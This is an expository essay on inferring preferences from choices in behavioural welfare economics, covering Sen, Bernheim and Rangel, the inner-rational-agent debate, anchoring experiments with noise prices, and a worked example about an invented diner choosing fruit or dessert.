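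Amartya Sen rejected the idea that people always choose to benefit themselves. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished *sympathy*, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from *commitment*, where you act because you think it right even though something else would leave you better off. If two people gave the same sum to the same charity, one from sympathy and one from commitment, their donations alone wouldn't show which of them was better off for giving.

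Sen later argued that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing their motives. Suppose a guest declines the last apple in a bowl but would take an apple if there were two. This fails Samuelson's test, because the guest chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other. But the choices make sense if the guest wants an apple and thinks it is rude to take the last one.

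An economist can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options, which makes the guest consistent again. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if every feature of a situation counts as part of the option, each option is available in only one situation, and past choices can't guide anyone. They suggest asking whether a feature would remain if somebody else made the decision. A car is still red if someone else picks it for you, but taking the last apple is no longer rude if the host hands it to you. The guest's refusal is therefore poor evidence about whether they would like to be given it.

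That leaves commitment, where the best response is to claim less. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as an overall judgement that can include concern for other people. He treats it as evidence about well-being, not as well-being itself. On this view, a modeller can say that a donor values the charity's work without saying that the donor gained by giving.

### Setting aside unreliable choices

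A simplified diner who always orders fruit in advance and always takes dessert at the table also fails Samuelson's test. Bernheim and Rangel developed a method for such cases that still relies on choices. They describe each situation by the set of options X and the conditions d that affect the choice but don't matter to whoever is judging the person's welfare, such as the order of a menu. They then say that x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if

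y is never chosen in any situation (X, d) where x is also available.

They count only situations where they consider choices a fair guide to welfare. Under weak assumptions, this relation contains no cycles, so an adviser who follows it can't lead someone from a to b to c and back to a while calling every step an improvement. It also never conflicts with a choice made in one of the situations that count.

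However, this approach often gives no answer. The simplified diner takes each food in one of the two situations, so neither food is unambiguously chosen over the other. Bernheim accepts such gaps. If someone would sell an object for anything from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, he concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. But noise can also leave gaps. The original diner sometimes takes each food in both situations, and even one accidental choice in a thousand would make a comparison ambiguous. To discard accidents, a modeller must first decide which choices were accidental.

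Bernheim and Rangel do allow us to discard some choices. They call a situation *suspect* if the person misunderstands what the options are, and define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices elsewhere. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. We don't need a theory of their deeper values to conclude that they misjudged where the traffic would come from.

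Bernheim later explained why this kind of correction is easier to defend than others. In his example, Norma likes apples better than pears. A red box holds apples and a yellow box holds pears, but she picks the yellow one because she misremembers it as holding bananas. She is mistaken about what is in the box, not about which fruit she prefers. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found many errors in people's judgements about how to get what they want, but none in their judgements about what to want for its own sake.

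The diner who wrongly thought the fruit bowl might be empty is like Norma, and telling them it is full would correct the mistake. The diner who feels a pull towards food within reach is harder to classify, because they may know exactly what both foods are like. Some people would trust the advance order because it is free of temptation, while others would trust the choice at the table because only a hungry person fully appreciates the dessert. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this.

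Other evidence might show which choices to set aside when judging what a person values. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards when the user sees cues associated with the drug. They therefore set aside choices made when those cues were present. To treat dessert at the table in the same way, a modeller would need evidence, beyond the difference between the two records, that seeing it makes the diner expect more enjoyment than they get.

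### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Many behavioural economists go further and try to work out what a person would choose without errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats people as perfectly consistent choosers trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The pull model of the diner has this form, with a fixed preference for fruit and a distortion added at the table.

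One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They then imagine Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would benefit his health. If reasoning doesn't determine how to weigh pleasure against health, he may still feel drawn to whichever food is more prominent, and taking it would not be a reasoning error. Correcting all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices just as dependent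 on the display.

A defender could require SuperReasoner to settle on one ranking anyway. Infante and colleagues reply that SuperReasoner might have to invent the ranking, in which case Joe would hardly have had that preference all along. Requiring consistency also doesn't determine which choice to change, since Joe would be consistent if he always took cake or always took fruit.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, defends a more modest version of the idea. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer that his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. We need only attend to the rest of what he thinks and feels, without supposing that there is a second person inside him.

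In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues argue that Joe's regrets depend on the situation too. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had found at the counter that he couldn't afford it, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which mood reflects his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on when we ask.

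This is a good objection to treating one of Joe's regrets as his real preference, but it doesn't show that people never have settled preferences. Infante and colleagues agree that someone who pays extra for identical electricity has made a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Hausman's evidence would be stronger if Joe regretted the cake in every mood, including when he was hungry.

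The objection largely doesn't apply to Bernheim's method. He thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience into a single judgement only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. He therefore doesn't assume that they have a complete set of true preferences, and he is willing to report a range. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to a choice of axiom. Some approaches infer true preferences by assuming that these don't depend on context, and others by assuming consumer sovereignty, which broadly means deferring to the person's own choices.

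### Prices that follow a random number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether people have a value in mind before anyone asks for it. They showed 55 business students six products, such as wine and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. The researchers used a random procedure to decide whether an answer led to a real purchase, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

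In most of the other experiments, people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. They had already heard a sample, so they knew what they were pricing.

| What people valued | Participants | Random or arbitrary number they saw first | Average with low numbers | Average with high numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | 55 | Last two digits of social security number | $16 | $56 |
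| Noise lasting 10 to 60 seconds | 132 | 10¢ or 50¢ | 40¢ | 60¢ |
| Noise lasting 100 to 600 seconds | 90 | First three digits, read as dollars and cents | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| 30 seconds of noise, in an auction | 53 | 10¢ or $1 | 38¢ | $1.32 |
| Longest noise preferred to an unpleasant drink | 59 | One or three minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

The keyboard row compares the lowest and highest fifths of the social security numbers, and the row below the 10-to-60-second noise compares the lower and upper halves.

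Within each group, the answers were orderly. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and on average people always asked for more money to hear a longer noise. Even with practice, the first number still affected people's answers after nine rounds. It also affected bids in the auctions, which became more alike within each group but still differed between groups that had started with different numbers.

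In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and considered a different price before valuing each one. Half saw the prices in the order 10¢, 50¢ and 90¢, and half in reverse. For the last noise, the group that had started at 90¢ asked for 63¢ on average, even though it had just considered a price of 10¢. The group that had started at 10¢ and had just considered 90¢ asked for only 45¢. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people's first answer is partly arbitrary and that they then try to stay consistent with it.

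Consistency is therefore weaker evidence of a prior value than Samuelson's test suggests. Someone who remembers their earlier answers and sticks to them will pass, even if a random number determined the first one. A reward function fitted to one group's prices would fit well and correctly predict higher prices for longer noises, but it would predict the wrong prices for the other group.

After the 90-person experiment, however, participants ranked the noise against events such as missing a bus or spilling an ice cream, and the number they had seen had no detectable effect on the ranking. This may be partly because people knew how annoying the noise was but not how much money that was worth. Money can't be the whole explanation, because the first number also changed how much noise people would accept to avoid the drink, a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. People's preferences seem to be most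 stable in how they rank similar things, and least stable in how much of one kind of thing they would trade for another.

These effects may be unusually large. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) used a similar procedure with ordinary goods and lotteries and found much weaker effects. But in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

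Bernheim and Rangel can treat the first number as one of the conditions that shouldn't matter and report the range of prices it produces. But the range depends on which numbers the researcher happens to try. For 30 seconds of noise, the two auction groups averaged 38¢ and $1.32, and a more extreme starting price might have widened the gap. (These are also averages for different people, so they don't give the range for any one person.)

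These experiments give more reason to doubt the size of the invented diner's preference than its direction. Most people have eaten enough fruit and dessert to know which they like better, but it is less clear that anyone likes fruit more than dessert by exactly 0.65.

### What the person endorses

If people's choices depend on the situation, one could ask which of their desires they approve of. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between *first-order desires*, which are for things, and *second-order desires*, which are about what to want. Second-order desires are much like the meta-preferences in Ashton and Franklin's proposal. Brown sees acting on the desires one endorses as part of being true to oneself, so a smoker who wishes to quit but lights another cigarette is not fully acting as themselves.

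Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who want to build recommendation systems on large language models, make a similar proposal about choices. They define *considered preferences* as what people would choose with adequate information, more options and sufficient self-control, and argue that recommenders should serve these instead of following clicks.

Both proposals face a difficulty because what a person endorses can change. Someone hungry may forget how they will feel tomorrow, but someone calm may also forget how good a dessert is to a hungry person. Choosing in advance doesn't guarantee calm, as with the office workers who ordered next week's snacks while hungry. Information can also change what someone endorses, and people under pressure may approve of whatever ends the pressure. A modeller who requires "sufficient" self-control has already decided which impulses a person ought to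 resist.

Asking people what they value can also create the answer. Brown describes a lawyer who doesn't realise she would rather be a painter until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Brown doesn't think this makes her answer arbitrary, because a good answer still has to fit facts about her, such as the work she enjoys and the people she likes to be with. That seems right, but several answers might fit those facts.

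The modeller also can't settle which choices should count by asking the person. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the answer is just one more choice, made at a particular time and in a particular mood. If the modeller justified giving it priority by asking the person to choose between it and the others, that choice would need justifying too, and so on without end.

Asking on several occasions is more useful than asking once. If the diner endorses fruit when hungry, after dinner, and after reading about the health effects of both foods, we don't need to decide which answer should count. If the answers differ, the modeller should report the difference.

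### Five claims and the evidence for them

These arguments concern different claims that people often make in the same words. "She prefers fruit" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the modeller must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| She will choose fruit again here | Past choices in this setting, checked against new ones | Whether the setting has stayed the same |
| She would choose fruit in a changed setting | Choices in that setting, or in others that vary the same feature | Whether the settings are similar enough |
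| She would choose fruit if informed and unhurried | Choices after someone has corrected her false beliefs and given her time | Which facts matter and how much time is enough |
| She endorses choosing fruit on reflection | Her answers on several occasions and in different moods | Which answer counts if they differ |
| She is better off with fruit | Her health, enjoyment and satisfaction after each food, ideally assigned at random | What well-being consists of and how to weigh its parts |

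The first two claims are forecasts, and whether two settings are alike is a question of fact. The next two can also be forecasts if the modeller states the conditions. For example, "she will choose fruit after reading this leaflet and waiting ten minutes" is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks about values. The modeller makes the normative assumption by saying that the choice after ten minutes, and not the immediate one, shows what the person values.

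Without such an assumption, a modeller can't claim that she is better off. The modeller can measure her blood sugar and how much she enjoyed the meal, but has to decide how much enjoyment is worth a given risk to her health. The digital addiction experiment, for instance, measured well-being directly as well as app use, but someone still had to choose what went into the well-being index.

Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the next. Sen's committed donor may be well informed, take their time and endorse the gift, and still be worse off for giving it. Someone can also benefit from a medicine they would never choose. A modeller should therefore name the claim the evidence supports and avoid the word "prefers" where it could express more than one claim.

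### A model statement for dessert and fruit

For the invented diner, a careful statement of findings might read as follows.

The diner took dessert on 70 of 100 evenings when it was within reach and the fruit was in the kitchen, but chose it 34 times in 100 when ordering a day ahead. If nothing changes and the evenings are independent, the long-run shares are probably between 61% and 79% for the first setting and between 25% and 43% for the second. At least two explanations fit both records. The diner may have the same tastes at both times but feel a pull of about 1.5 towards food within reach. If that pull is no part of what the diner values, and choices are otherwise noisily optimal with β = 1, the diner values fruit more by about 0.65. Alternatively, the diner's tastes may vary, so that dessert is the better choice on about 70% of evenings and the diner often doesn't know in advance which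 evenings those will be. Putting the dessert in the kitchen beside the fruit would help to separate these explanations, because the diner would then take dessert on about 34% of evenings under the first and about 70% under the second. A result near 34% would be evidence of a pull, but would not show that giving in to it is a mistake. Nobody has checked what the diner believes about the two foods, asked which choice the diner endorses, or measured how the diner fares after eating each one, so the records support forecasts for these two settings but not a claim that the diner is better off with fruit. Holding the diner to the advance order would also require assuming that the order, and not the choice at the table, shows what the diner values.
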